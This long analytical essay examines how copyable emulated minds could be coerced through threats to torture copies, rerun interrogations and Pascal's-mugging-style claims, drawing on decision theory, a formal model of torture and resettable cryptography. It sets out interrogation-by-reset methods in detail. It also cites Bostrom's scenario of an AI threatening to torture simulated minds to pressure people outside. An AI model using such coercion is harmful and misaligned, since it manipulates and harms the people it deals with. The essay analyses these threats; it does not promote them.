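# Coercing copyable minds: tortured copies, rerun interrogations and blackmail by simulated suffering

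## What copying and resetting a mind makes possible

A copyable mind is one that a computer can store in full as data, duplicate and run again. The usual example is an emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to keep that person's memories and habits of thought. Nobody has built one. If someone does, whoever holds a copy of the file will be able to put pressure on the emulated person in ways that hardly work against a human being with one body and one continuous life. Decision theory, game theory and the philosophy of belief about who and where one is all bear on how to answer such pressure.

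Suppose an emulated woman is a company's treasurer. She knows the password to its reserves, and large payments also need her approval from inside the company's network. An attacker breaks into the server that holds her backups and copies the latest file. She notices nothing and keeps working. When the attacker runs the file on his own machine, a mind wakes up that remembers her childhood, knows the password and believes it is the treasurer.

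Someone who wants a password from a copied mind probably has to wake it, because he cannot look the password up. A brain stores a memory in the strengths of a great many connections, and engineers may not know how to read them. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulated people, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) assumes that engineers will copy brains while still understanding them too poorly to do more than tweak them.

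### Snapshots, resets and runs

The stolen file is a snapshot, a stored state from which a mind can be started any number of times. Each continuation from it is a run. Resetting the mind returns it to the snapshot and erases everything it has experienced since. The attacker can do runs one after another, asking a question, resetting the mind and asking again in a different way, or he can load the snapshot on a hundred machines and do a hundred runs at once. On a fully deterministic machine, runs with identical inputs would end identically, so he would have to vary something each time. He may also have a choice of snapshots. Hanson reckons that emulated people could afford to archive themselves every five subjective minutes. If a treasurer kept all her archives, a thief could choose from about a hundred thousand snapshots a year, including those from her worst days.

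Everything a running copy sees and hears comes through the machine, so the attacker controls the world it experiences. Hanson expects emulated people to agree occasionally to enter simulations they cannot tell from reality, but someone who has stolen a copy can put it in one without its agreement. The attacker also sets the copy's speed. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective year takes a little under nine hours. Hanson puts the cost of hardware roughly in proportion to speed, so a subjective year costs about the same at any speed. Running the copy faster lets the attacker fit more subjective time in before a deadline or a police raid. He can keep it running for as long as he pays for the hardware, and when he has finished he can delete the copy, which is the only witness.

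In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman (2023) warn that someone could imprison, mistreat, copy or murder digital minds invisibly inside one computer. They also hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. They offer their propositions "very tentatively", and this one is open to dispute, but if it is right, every extra run of a tortured copy adds more suffering.

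### What the attacker can do with the file

An attacker who has copied someone's mind can use the copies as hostages. For example, he can threaten to torture a copy of a treasurer unless she approves a payment. The copy has the treasurer's own past and attachments, and the attacker can make as many copies as his hardware will run, whereas an ordinary kidnapper has to capture each hostage. The threat depends on duplication because the original must stay free to meet the demand while the attacker holds another instance of her.

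An attacker can leave the original mind alone and interrogate a copy for a password. If the copy refuses, he resets it and tries again. A human prisoner remembers earlier sessions, learns what the interrogator is after, and may fall ill or die, but a reset copy meets every attempt as if it were the first, while the attacker keeps his notes. This attack depends on the reset, which lets him keep trying even if each attempt is unlikely to work, and he needs to succeed only once. Bostrom and Shulman add that an attacker could experiment on exact copies to find a mind's psychological weak points and perfect an attack that would then work on every other copy of that mind.

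An attacker can also use the file to make the treasurer doubt who she is. He tells her that he has started a thousand copies of her, each sitting at what looks like this desk and reading this message, and that he will torture every copy that refuses. Even if she does not care about copies, she has to consider that she might be one. If the copies are exact and the attacker controls their inputs, so that each has her memories and sees what she sees, she cannot tell which one she is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, and the case for yielding starts from Adam Elga's argument about how to divide one's belief among such positions. But the doubt could also work against the attacker. Hanson expects emulated people in unusual situations to suspect a simulation, and he thinks this would make them especially loyal, since a tempting or frightening moment might be a test. The treasurer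 could reasonably wonder whether her employer wrote the message.

### What exists today

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or a mouse's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, and "simulation" for one that only matches the brain's outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one. An attacker who questioned such a model of the treasurer would get a plausible but wrong password.

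Researchers still have little of the data needed to copy a human mind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its neurons. The largest map of a whole brain is of a male fruit fly's, which has over 166,000 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented it for Google Research in September, in *A connectomics milestone*. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the fly's, and they write that modelling it "remains out of reach".

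In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported its plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* persuasively rebuts the upload claim, pointing out that Eon's virtual body came with walking and grooming already programmed into it and that the brain model merely switched these routines on. The foundation, which works on brain emulation itself, also says that an "upload" without the memories of a specific individual is a generic model. Such a model would be useless to a thief trying to extract someone's password.

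The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that full emulations are three to eight years away for flies and zebrafish and "a few decades" away for humans. A newer project at Stanford University aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), its scientists plan to spend five years collecting data to train the model, and questions remain about whether the project is feasible. A model trained this way could well be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

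Operators of language models already routinely save them, reset them and run them in parallel. A model is a file of numbers, and its operator loads the same file on many machines and starts many conversations from the same state. Nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless someone adds a store of memories. When a user asks for a new answer to the same question, the software discards the old answer and runs the model again from the point just before it.

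Whether such a system can suffer is disputed, and the dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Singh, 2026) describes an anonymous coder's "AI torture chamber", which used a mathematical pattern associated with descriptions of pain to make language models write about extreme suffering. In October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. It exempted testing and research, and said it remained "highly uncertain" about the models' moral status. *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has repeated that current systems have no experiences and cannot suffer. The philosopher Thomas Nagel also dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots, according to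 *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (Sandle, 2026). But *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (Berg, 2025) argues that a growing body of evidence makes such dismissal untenable.

Researchers currently have no definitive test for whether an AI is conscious. NDTV's *Can AI Become Conscious?* cites a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others, who judged that no AI system of that time was conscious but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met their indicators of consciousness. A model's own account of its pain is weak evidence, because the model has learned from human writing how people describe pain.

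The dispute over whether copies can feel anything matters much more for some attacks than for others. An interrogator can rerun a language model a thousand times to extract a secret, and his chances of success don't depend on whether the model feels anything. But a threat to torture copies works only on someone who believes that copies can suffer, or who cares about them for some other reason.

### Why writers on emulation feared theft

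*The Age of Em* assumes that emulations are cheap and applies standard economics and social science to predict what would follow. Hanson concludes that some emulated people would let anyone copy and run them, but most would fear mind theft "as a route to torture, slavery, exposed secrets, and lost investments". There is no emulated population to check this forecast against. His own economics also weakens the motive for slavery, because wages in his scenario fall close to the cost of the hardware, which removes most of the profit from owning slaves. Low wages would not deter a thief who wants a secret or a hold over the original, so these motives for coercion remain. Hanson does say that many strategies against mind theft would be available.

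How well these attacks would work depends on computer security. So does the whole assessment in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014), though its concern was catastrophe on the scale of nations. Eckersley and Sandberg argued that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can in practice enforce their property rights in computing time, but is more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. Likewise, publishing the technology makes it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favoured the more hopeful view and open research. The argument also applies to a single victim, because each of the attacks on the treasurer needs a stolen file and a machine on which to run it unobserved.

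Bostrom and Shulman explain that there would be many attackers because someone who hacks or replaces a digital population and leaves the hardware intact can take over its production, whereas killing a human population destroys what it produces. They write that such piracy could amount to kidnapping. The size of the file helps defenders somewhat, because it slows theft over a network. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron for a mouse model. At that rate, a human brain would need about 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would take 12 to 24 days to copy over a ten-gigabit line. Compression could shorten the transfer and more detailed neurons would lengthen it, but an insider could avoid it by walking out with the backup.

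### Judging a threat

Suppose the theft has happened and the message has arrived. The treasurer values approving the payment at −100 and the torture of a copy at −400 on her own scale. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. She thinks the attacker will carry out his threat with probability *p* if she refuses. Refusing then has an expected value of −400*p* and yielding one of −100, so yielding is better whenever *p* is above one quarter. This assumes that he leaves the copy alone once she has paid, which she cannot check.

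Much therefore depends on *p*, and there is a reason to think it is low. Someone who makes a threat, in the strict sense, says he will do harm unless a demand is met, and would have no reason to do that harm otherwise. Once the treasurer has refused for good, torture uses the attacker's computing time, risks his discovery and gains him nothing. His threat is credible only if she has grounds to expect him to carry it out anyway. He might enjoy cruelty, or need his next victim to believe his threats.

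Or he might make a commitment that he cannot or will not later undo. He could write a program that begins the torture at midnight unless the payment arrives, and lock himself out of it. The treasurer can commit herself too, for instance by giving up the power to approve payments alone. Bostrom and Shulman hope that AI will make credible commitments possible and so discourage hardball bargaining. That seems too hopeful as a general rule, because an extortionist can also make such commitments, and much depends on who commits first.

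So far she has judged a single act, after receiving the threat. She could instead judge a policy, a rule for responding to this kind of situation, by its results over all the cases in which she will apply it or somebody will predict it. Suppose ten attackers a year consider threatening her, and each can find out beforehand how she would respond. (An attacker who holds her snapshot can find out by trying the threat on the copy.) If her policy is to yield, all ten threaten her and she loses 100 to each, or 1,000 in total. If her policy is to refuse, she loses 400 for each attacker who threatens her anyway and carries out the threat, so refusing is the better policy as long as no more than two do. Yet when she faces any one attacker who is certain to carry out his threat, she loses 100 by yielding and 400 by refusing, so yielding is the better act. Defenders of functional decision theory think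 she should follow the better policy. Whether so few attackers would persist is a separate, factual question.

The treasurer could respond in four ways. She can yield, because she thinks the harm is worse than the loss or that she may herself be the copy who will suffer it. She can refuse every such threat as a policy and accept the consequences when an attacker isn't deterred. She can redirect the threat by coming to care about some harmless extra thing, so that attackers target that instead. Or she can leave the attacker nothing to take by making snapshots that no thief can run and requiring more than one mind to approve payments.

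## Threatening to torture copies

In the simplest version of the hostage threat, the treasurer knows she is the original, because the attacker wakes his copies of her in a bare room that looks nothing like her office and tells her so. He says he will torture them unless she approves the payment. (If he could make her doubt that she was the original, she would also have a selfish reason to pay.) She will feel none of the pain herself, so the threat works only if she cares what happens to the copies. There are three main views on whether she should.

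### Whether the original should care

On one view the copy is the treasurer, or continues her in the way that matters. The best-known support for this comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that surgeons divided his brain and transplanted each half into a different body. Two people wake up, both with Parfit's memories and character. They cannot both be identical to him, since they are two people and he was one. But he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and it seems absurd that he should die because both did. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. Psychological continuity consists of the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to her later self, and someone can have it with two successors. Bostrom and Shulman similarly hold that an emulation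 can count as survival for the person emulated, and that moving from one computer to another can give a mind what it wants from staying alive.

Parfit's argument helps the attacker less than it seems to. Before the operation, Parfit has reason to care about both successors, but afterwards neither successor has the same reason to care about the other. The treasurer who reads the message is in the position of a successor. She had a selfish reason to dread the torture at the moment of the backup, but she no longer does, because the copy branched off then. It knows nothing of what she has done since, and she will never remember what happens to it. She may feel closer to it than to anyone else alive, but that is more like feeling for a twin than fear for herself.

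An attacker who still has access to the server could therefore do better by threatening to copy her tonight and torture the copy. The copy would remember reading his message and refusing his demand. On Parfit's view, she has about as much reason to fear this as to fear her own pain tomorrow.

A second view is that the copy is another person, whose suffering counts like anyone's. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, defend something close to this using an imaginary emulation called Emma. Her developers erase her memory, roll her back to her most productive states, run copies of her in virtual surroundings, and induce stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has thoughts they want to eliminate. Bradley and Saad argue that much of this would be grossly wrong if done to a human being, and that the developers plausibly wrong Emma too. The developers built Emma from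 the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of anyone in particular, and an objection to her treatment cannot depend on her being someone's second self.

A principle proposed by Bostrom and Shulman supports the same conclusion. It holds that if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, neither what they are made of nor how they came into existence should affect their moral status. Bostrom and Shulman allow for possible exceptions, for example if relationships with others can raise a being's status. Without such an exception, a hostage that an attacker started up this morning matters as much as one born forty years ago.

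The second view exposes many more people to the threat than the first. If the treasurer objects to suffering as such, the attacker doesn't need her file. He can torture copies of a stranger, or of an emulation that anybody can download, and he can send the same message to anyone who cares about their suffering, including a biological human who has never had a backup.

On the third view, the copy is no concern of hers. She may mean only that the copy isn't her, in which case she has no selfish reason to give in but still has a moral one. To be wholly unmoved, she must also believe that the copy feels nothing, or care about nobody but herself. A society might try to help her by denying unauthorised copies any standing, so that nobody gains by making them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies made by illegal mass-replication might have less political power than similar minds, partly to reduce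 the incentive to make them. But denying a copy a vote doesn't change how much torture hurts it. Someone who believes that the copy suffers but ignores it to discourage attackers has adopted a policy of refusal, and has to defend it as a policy.

### Which agents this threat can reach

Caring about others may seem to be simply a weakness here. A paperclip maximizer, a stock imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, would not care about a threat to torture simulated people. If it had to bargain with an AI that does care about people, it could make that threat without being vulnerable to it.

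The usual reply is that a paperclip maximizer can be threatened through its paperclips. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* imagines humans and a paperclip maximizer competing for a substance that can either cure a fatal disease or make paperclips. If both sides cooperate, two billion lives are saved and two paperclips are made. If both defect, one billion lives are saved and one paperclip is made. The comparison is meant to appal the reader, but the maximizer values one more paperclip above any number of human lives. Anyone who can make or destroy paperclips can therefore threaten to destroy some or to make fewer. A threat requires only that an attacker has two options, one of which the victim likes less, and chooses between them according to whether the victim complies.

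This reply is correct, but an asymmetry remains. An attacker who makes a paperclip and then melts it leaves the maximizer no worse off. To harm it, he has to destroy paperclips that already exist or prevent ones that would have existed without him. Simulating a paperclip and destroying it does no harm either, because a simulated paperclip isn't a paperclip. But on the second view, a simulated person in agony is a real person in agony, and an attacker can create one using only his own machines.

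The asymmetry concerns what an attacker must get hold of before he can do any harm. It therefore doesn't depend on having a privileged baseline for measuring harm or a way to compare one agent's losses with another's, though one could fairly object that neither exists. An agent is exposed to manufactured victims if it regards some state of affairs as worse than nothing and other people can produce that state with their own resources. A maximizer that regarded bent paperclips as worse than no paperclips could be threatened by anyone with wire and pliers. A person who valued happy lives but was indifferent to suffering would be safe from this particular threat, though few people would want to stop caring about suffering to gain that safety.

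### Hostages made for the purpose

Bostrom discussed hostages of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how a highly capable AI might do great harm. He used the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of conscious minds inside the AI's own computations. He considered blackmail as one motive, since an AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds to influence someone outside. Such an AI would not need a stolen file or a second machine, because its hostages would be part of its own thinking. Bostrom and Shulman accept that protective rules may therefore have to cover an AI's private thought. Bostrom also noted that the AI might promise to reward its simulations as a bribe to someone who cares about them.

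The harm an attacker can threaten grows with his hardware, because the runs don't need to communicate and twice as many machines can do twice as many runs. If a sceptic rejects Bostrom and Shulman's way of counting experience and thinks that exact repetition adds no suffering, the attacker can show each copy something slightly different.

Running the copies faster multiplies the harm further. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a computation in half the time gives the same quantity of experience. If so, a million machines, each running one mind at a thousand times human speed, would produce a billion subjective years of experience in a calendar year, about an eighth of what all living humans experience in that time.

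A kidnapper who frees his hostage gives up his means of pressure, but the thief still has the file after the treasurer pays, and he cannot easily prove that he has deleted every copy. At best, the payment stops him for a while, and she should expect another demand. Paying therefore looks worse than it did in the earlier calculation.

The police, though, can end the torture at once by destroying the machine, an option they lack in a human siege. The treasurer herself would still be alive in her office. Someone who regards the copy as a separate person may see this as killing it, but might still prefer that to leaving it to be tortured.

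### What would count as proof

The treasurer has good reason to doubt that any copies exist. An attacker who only wants money can lie and avoid the cost of running them. A recording of her own voice screaming would prove little, since he could have faked it from other recordings of her. Even a genuine recording would show only that he had tortured a copy once, and he could replay it with every new demand.

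A conversation with the copy would be better evidence. She could ask it about something she has never written down or told anyone, which a language model trained on her messages and diary would have to guess. If the copy correctly answers several questions she has just thought of, the attacker is almost certainly running her file.

She still wouldn't know how many copies the attacker had, because he could reset one copy between calls and present it as a thousand different ones. She also wouldn't know whether a pleading copy was suffering, since he might have threatened to torture it unless it pleaded convincingly. Even if a copy seemed calm, he might have tortured it for a subjective year and reset it a minute before the call, so that it couldn't remember the pain.

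A biological human can also doubt that software feels anything. Bostrom and Shulman believe that sufficiently faithful emulations would be conscious, and they cite the philosopher John Searle as someone who disagrees. A human who agreed with Searle could dismiss the copy's screams as output. The treasurer can't do this so easily, because she is an emulation herself. If she is conscious, the same file running on similar hardware presumably is too, but she still doesn't know how many copies there are or what the attacker is doing to them.

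An inspection might settle those. Bostrom and Shulman propose auditing private computers with a digital inspector, a mind that has full access, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of everything else. Their aim is to protect digital minds, but an extortionist could admit such an inspector to prove that his hostages were real. She should trust its report only if it can see all of his hardware and runs on hardware he doesn't control. Otherwise he can deceive the inspector about his machines, as he deceives the copies about their surroundings.

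The target of a threat may also do harm by asking for proof. If she gives in only when she sees good evidence of torture, an attacker who would otherwise have bluffed has a reason to torture someone. If he knows that no evidence will make her give in, torture is no more useful to him than a bluff.

### Pascal's mugging

Doubt protects her only up to a point, because the attacker can claim to have more hostages. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the copies exist and that he will torture them if she refuses. With the earlier values of −400 for each tortured copy and −100 for the payment, refusing has an expected value of −0.4 if he claims to have one copy, so she should refuse. If he claims to have a thousand copies and she finds this just as likely, the expected value of refusing is −400, and by the same reasoning she should pay.

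In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, described an extreme version of this threat in his essay *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger claims that our world is a simulation and demands five dollars. He threatens that unless he is paid, he will use powers from outside the simulation to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The number is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but mathematicians can write it with a handful of symbols. Some formal theories of reasoning assign higher probabilities to simpler hypotheses. Under such theories, adding a few symbols vastly increases the number of victims but makes the stranger's story only slightly more complicated, and so only slightly less probable.

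Bostrom published a dialogue with the same title in 2009. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a vast reward, which shows that promises can raise the same difficulty as threats.

The argument depends on how fast the treasurer's credence falls as the claimed number of copies rises. The table gives the expected loss from refusing under two assumptions. Under the first, credence falls tenfold each time the claimed number rises a hundredfold. Under the second, it falls a hundredfold, in proportion to the claim.

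| Copies claimed | Credence, falling slowly | Expected loss | Credence, falling in proportion | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 1 in 100,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 400 | 1 in 10 million | 4 |

If her credence falls slowly as the threatened number grows, the attacker can add zeros until the loss exceeds 100, but the loss doesn't grow if her credence falls in proportion to the number.

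Robin Hanson, replying to Yudkowsky, gave a reason for the probability to fall in proportion to the number of lives at stake. Few people can decide the fate of a very large number of others. If each person with such power has a million others depending on her, only about one person in a million can have it. So before looking at any particular evidence, a person should think she is about a million times less likely to control the fate of a million people than the fate of one.

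This is the most convincing reply because it explains why the size of the claim should itself count against it. But Yudkowsky later pointed out that if the number is large enough, someone who applied the rule strictly would keep disbelieving the stranger whatever she saw, even if he tore open the sky in front of her.

Another reply is to cap how bad any outcome can be. If nothing can be worse than −1,000,000 on the treasurer's scale, she can ignore every threat she considers less likely than one in ten thousand, however many victims it involves. But near the cap, another million people in agony would make almost no difference to her, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that everyone's suffering counts equally.

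She could instead disregard all probabilities below some threshold, but many tiny risks can add up to a large one. With a threshold of one in a million, she would ignore each of ten million independent risks just below it, even though at least one of them would almost certainly happen.

One could also argue that wild possibilities cancel out, since for all she knows, some other being will torture just as many people if she *does* pay. This works only if the two possibilities balance almost exactly. When the numbers are vast, even a slight difference between them decides the matter, and the stranger's claim might create that difference even if it is very poor evidence.

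An attacker who doesn't claim magical powers is limited by his hardware. If one human emulation needs more than a petabyte of memory, running a million at once would take over a billion terabytes. The treasurer can ask whether anyone could hide a facility of that size. The attacker could use fewer machines by running the copies one after another, but that would take much longer.

She still can't dismiss a claim of a hundred copies, or perhaps a thousand, if emulations are cheap to run. Hanson's argument lowers the starting odds of a thousand-copy threat by a factor of about a thousand, but a few correct answers to private questions could easily make up for that. For threats of this size, she has to estimate how many copies the attacker can run and how likely he is to torture them after she refuses.

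## Rerunning an interrogation until it succeeds

An attacker who interrogates a copy of the treasurer to get her password doesn't need her to believe him or to care about copies, because she never learns of the interrogation. He may not even need to hurt anyone. If he wakes the copy in a good imitation of her office on what looks like an ordinary workday, it will probably log in, and he can read the password off the fake screen.

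Suppose the copy notices that a photograph is missing from the desk. It stops typing and demands to know where it is. The attacker resets it, adds a photograph and tries again. The copy doesn't remember catching him out, but the attacker can use whatever it said in anger. He can also abandon the deception and threaten, bribe or plead.

### The odds of at least one success

Let *q* be the chance that the copy gives up the password in any one run. The chance that it holds out through *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that it gives in at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 0.001, that chance is 63% after 1,000 runs and 95% after about 3,000.

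At a thousand times human speed, an interrogation that lasts a subjective hour takes 3.6 seconds, so one machine could run 3,000 of them in three hours. With 3,000 machines, the attacker could run them all at once and finish in seconds, but he couldn't use the results of one run to improve another. He would probably do best to work in batches, trying a hundred approaches at once, then dropping the worst and varying the rest for the next batch.

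If each run succeeds with probability *q*, an attacker who stops at the first success needs 1/*q* runs on average. At a cost of *c* per run, he would expect to spend *c*/*q*, so the search is worth running for a secret worth *V* whenever *q* is greater than *c*/*V*. At $10 a run and $1 million for the secret, the threshold is one in 100,000. Someone who gave in to one interrogation in 50,000 would seem unbreakable to any human interrogator, but this attacker would expect to spend $500,000 to get her $1 million secret. The threshold falls with the price of computing, and at one cent a run it would be one in 100 million.

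### When more runs add little

The formula assumes independent runs, so on a deterministic machine the attacker has to change something each time, even if only the wording of a question.

Small changes between runs may not be enough. Suppose the chance that someone gives in during a single run, averaged over everyone the attacker might rob, is one in a thousand. Each person might give in once in a thousand runs, or one person in a thousand might give in every time and the rest never. In the second case, 1,000 runs on one person are no better than one run, and he would do better to steal 1,000 different files. Real minds presumably fall somewhere in between. The treasurer's loyalties and mood are the same at the start of every run from one snapshot, but whether she believes a particular lie may well depend on how he tells it.

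Some minds may never give in, and the attacker doesn't know whether he has stolen one of those. Say he thinks it equally likely that the treasurer's *q* is 0.001 and that it is zero. His estimate of the chance that she can be broken at all should fall to 27% after 1,000 failures and about 5% after 3,000. At the prices above, another run is worth its cost as long as that chance exceeds 1%, so he should give up after about 4,600 failures, having spent $46,000. This limit does little to protect the treasurer, because if she can be broken, he has a 99% chance of breaking her before he reaches it.

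### Comparing answers

A frightened copy may say anything, true or not, to end an interrogation. *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (Baliga and Ely, 2016) cites the case of al-Libi, a suspect who linked Saddam Hussein to Al Qaeda under waterboarding. Lawrence Wilkerson, a former chief of staff at the US State Department, later said that there had been no contacts between them and that al-Libi had only wanted the torture to stop. *The economics of torture (updated)* (2009) summarises the economist Roger Koppl's 2005 argument that torture works as a way to get information only if the questioners can recognise the truth when they hear it and can credibly promise to stop once they have heard it.

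Whether the attacker can recognise the right password depends on where he can try it. If it opens an encrypted file on his own disk, he can test every answer immediately and safely, and a false confession wastes only one run. If it opens an account that locks after three wrong attempts, false confessions are a serious obstacle. Suppose one run in ten produces a false password and one in a thousand produces the true one. He then gets a hundred false passwords for every true one, but can try only three before the account locks.

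He can get round this by comparing answers from separate runs. After 10,000 runs he will have about 1,000 false passwords and ten true ones. If the copy makes up its lies on the spot, few of them will match, whereas the real password will be the same each time. An answer that turns up ten times is very probably the right one. Detectives question suspects separately for much the same reason, but they rarely have more than a few suspects whose answers they can compare.

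Comparing the copies' answers can also mislead the attacker, because they all come from the same person. If one copy decides to give the name of its first street as a false password, many others will do the same. And if the treasurer settled on a false password before the theft and rehearsed it, her copies will repeat it hundreds of times, making it look more credible than the real one. The attacker's best response would be to load an older archive, made after she learned the real password but before she invented the false one.

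### Which limits on torture survive copying

Baliga and Ely's paper presents a mathematical model of interrogation, and its results are discouraging for torturers. In each period, the torturer demands some information and, if he doesn't get it, tortures the suspect until the period ends. The suspect may know something or nothing. The torturer can check every answer, so a false confession is worth nothing to him. Each period of torture reduces the suspect's utility by *d* and the torturer's by *c*, which may stand for his moral discomfort, his risk of prosecution or the time he could have spent on another prisoner.

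If the torturer could commit in advance to how much torture he would use, he would threaten just enough to make silence worse than confession. If he can't, he has two problems. A suspect who confesses a little shows that he knows something, and the torturer will want the rest, so a suspect who foresees this says nothing. And the longer a suspect stays silent, the more he looks like someone who knows nothing. The torturer would rather not torture someone who has nothing to tell, so he will eventually stop, and an informed suspect who foresees this can hold out.

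Baliga and Ely prove that these problems limit how many periods of torture anyone can credibly threaten, however valuable the information is. If μ is the initial probability that the suspect knows something, the number of periods cannot exceed the largest *K* for which

(1 − μ) × [*c*/(*d* + *c*) + *c*/(2*d* + *c*) + … + *c*/(*Kd* + *c*)] ≤ μ.

When μ is one half and *c* equals *d*, the limit is two periods, however short the periods are. A torturer who can reconsider every minute can therefore threaten far less pain in total than one who reconsiders every day. As the length of the periods approaches zero, the value of torture also approaches zero.

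Their result is even starker for an all-or-nothing secret such as a password, half of which is useless. If the periods are short enough, torture extracts nothing and a rational torturer never starts. In the last period in which he might use torture, the torturer has to demand the whole secret, and a suspect who values it above one more period of pain will refuse. The torturer foresees this and doesn't torture. The period before is then effectively the last, so the same reasoning rules out torture there too, and so on back to the beginning.

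The treasurer shouldn't rely on this proof. She uses the password every day, so the attacker knows she has it. That makes μ equal to 1, which makes the left side of the inequality zero and removes the limit on periods. Her silence is no longer evidence that she doesn't know the password, although it may be evidence that she is one of those who never give in.

The attacker's costs are also much lower. If *c* is a tenth of *d* rather than equal to it, and μ is still one half, the limit rises from two periods to about 14,400. He also doesn't have to choose between prisoners, because he can question a second copy on a second machine. Running a copy faster makes each period longer for the copy. If the attacker checks his screen once a minute while the copy runs at a thousand times human speed, the copy endures almost 17 subjective hours of pain between one decision and the next.

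The proof about passwords also assumes that the suspect cares more about keeping the secret than about avoiding the next period of torture. If the secret got out, the original treasurer would lose her job and her employer would lose its reserves. Her copy will never return to that job, and it may expect the attacker to delete it whatever it says. It might hold out from loyalty, but it has less to lose by talking than she does.

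Above all, the suspect in the model never makes mistakes, which are what the rerun attack relies on. A proof that a rational prisoner would never confess doesn't show how often an exhausted one would, and an attacker who can run the interrogation thousands of times needs only one confession.

It is still hard for the attacker to make a believable promise to stop once the victim talks. Deleting a copy that has talked saves him money, so he has some reason to keep a promise of deletion, but the copy can't check that he will. The problem is also worse in one respect, because he keeps the file. If one copy reveals that there is a second account, he can reset it and ask every later copy about that account by name. Baliga and Ely quote an Al Qaeda manual which warns prisoners that giving "a little information" only brings more torture. A copy has even more reason to heed that warning, because what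 it says can bring more torture to copies that never said it.

Bribes have the same problem. In the model, payment works well if the law rules out torture, because an interrogator who has to pay for each answer gains nothing by breaking his word after the first. If torture remains available, he will prefer it once he knows that the prisoner can talk. The prisoner foresees this and won't trust the offer. A copy offered a long and happy simulated life would likewise have good reason not to believe the attacker.

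*Torture Is Not a Game*, a reply to a different formal model, raises a more basic objection to models of this kind, arguing that it is "dubious at best" to treat torture mainly as a strategic interaction between two players. The model it replies to was meant to substitute for data that nobody is likely to have. The objection has force for human prisoners, and it may apply to copies too. But someone who holds a copyable mind could collect the data by trying each method a thousand times, and would not need a model.

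### The same attack in cryptography

Cryptographers have studied an exact version of the rerun attack, which a few lines of arithmetic can illustrate. A prover wants to convince a verifier that she knows a secret number without revealing it. Claus-Peter Schnorr published one of the simplest methods for doing this in 1989. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits, but the method also works modulo 11, where counting goes from 0 to 10 and then starts again at 0.

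Suppose the secret is 3. The prover picks a fresh random value, say 4, and sends the verifier a disguised form of it, which fixes her choice but doesn't in practice reveal it. The verifier then sends a random challenge, say 2. The prover replies with the random value plus the challenge times the secret, which is 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The verifier can check the reply using public numbers that the prover computed from the secret and the random value. The reply alone reveals nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret, some random value would have produced 10.

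Now suppose the verifier is an attacker who can rewind the prover to just before the challenge. This time he sends 5. She still has the same random value, so she replies 4 + 5 × 3 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. He subtracts the first reply from the second, and the random value cancels out. The replies differ by 8 − 10 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11, and the challenges differ by 3. So three times the secret is 9, and the secret is 3.

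The prover followed the rules both times, and neither reply revealed anything by itself. She would never knowingly use the same random value to answer two challenges, but after the rewind she doesn't know that she has already answered one. A cleverer formula can't prevent this in a scheme of this type. Her replies convince the verifier that she knows the secret precisely because anyone who could answer both challenges could compute the secret.

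Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, showed that every zero-knowledge proof known at the time failed in this way. (In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns only that the claim is true.) They let the attacker clone the prover as often as he likes and question the clones in any order, and specify that no clone is aware of the other conversations, "nor of having been cloned". They worried that a thief could reset many smart cards by cutting off the power. Bellare (2001) examined login schemes against an attacker who can likewise reset the prover to an earlier state and question several instances at once.

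Ordinary servers have a related weakness. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek examined virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that an operator restarts more than once from the same snapshot. The random numbers can repeat, which can make encryption and digital signatures fail badly. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) describes cases in which the Linux random number generator produced the same bits every time the machine resumed.

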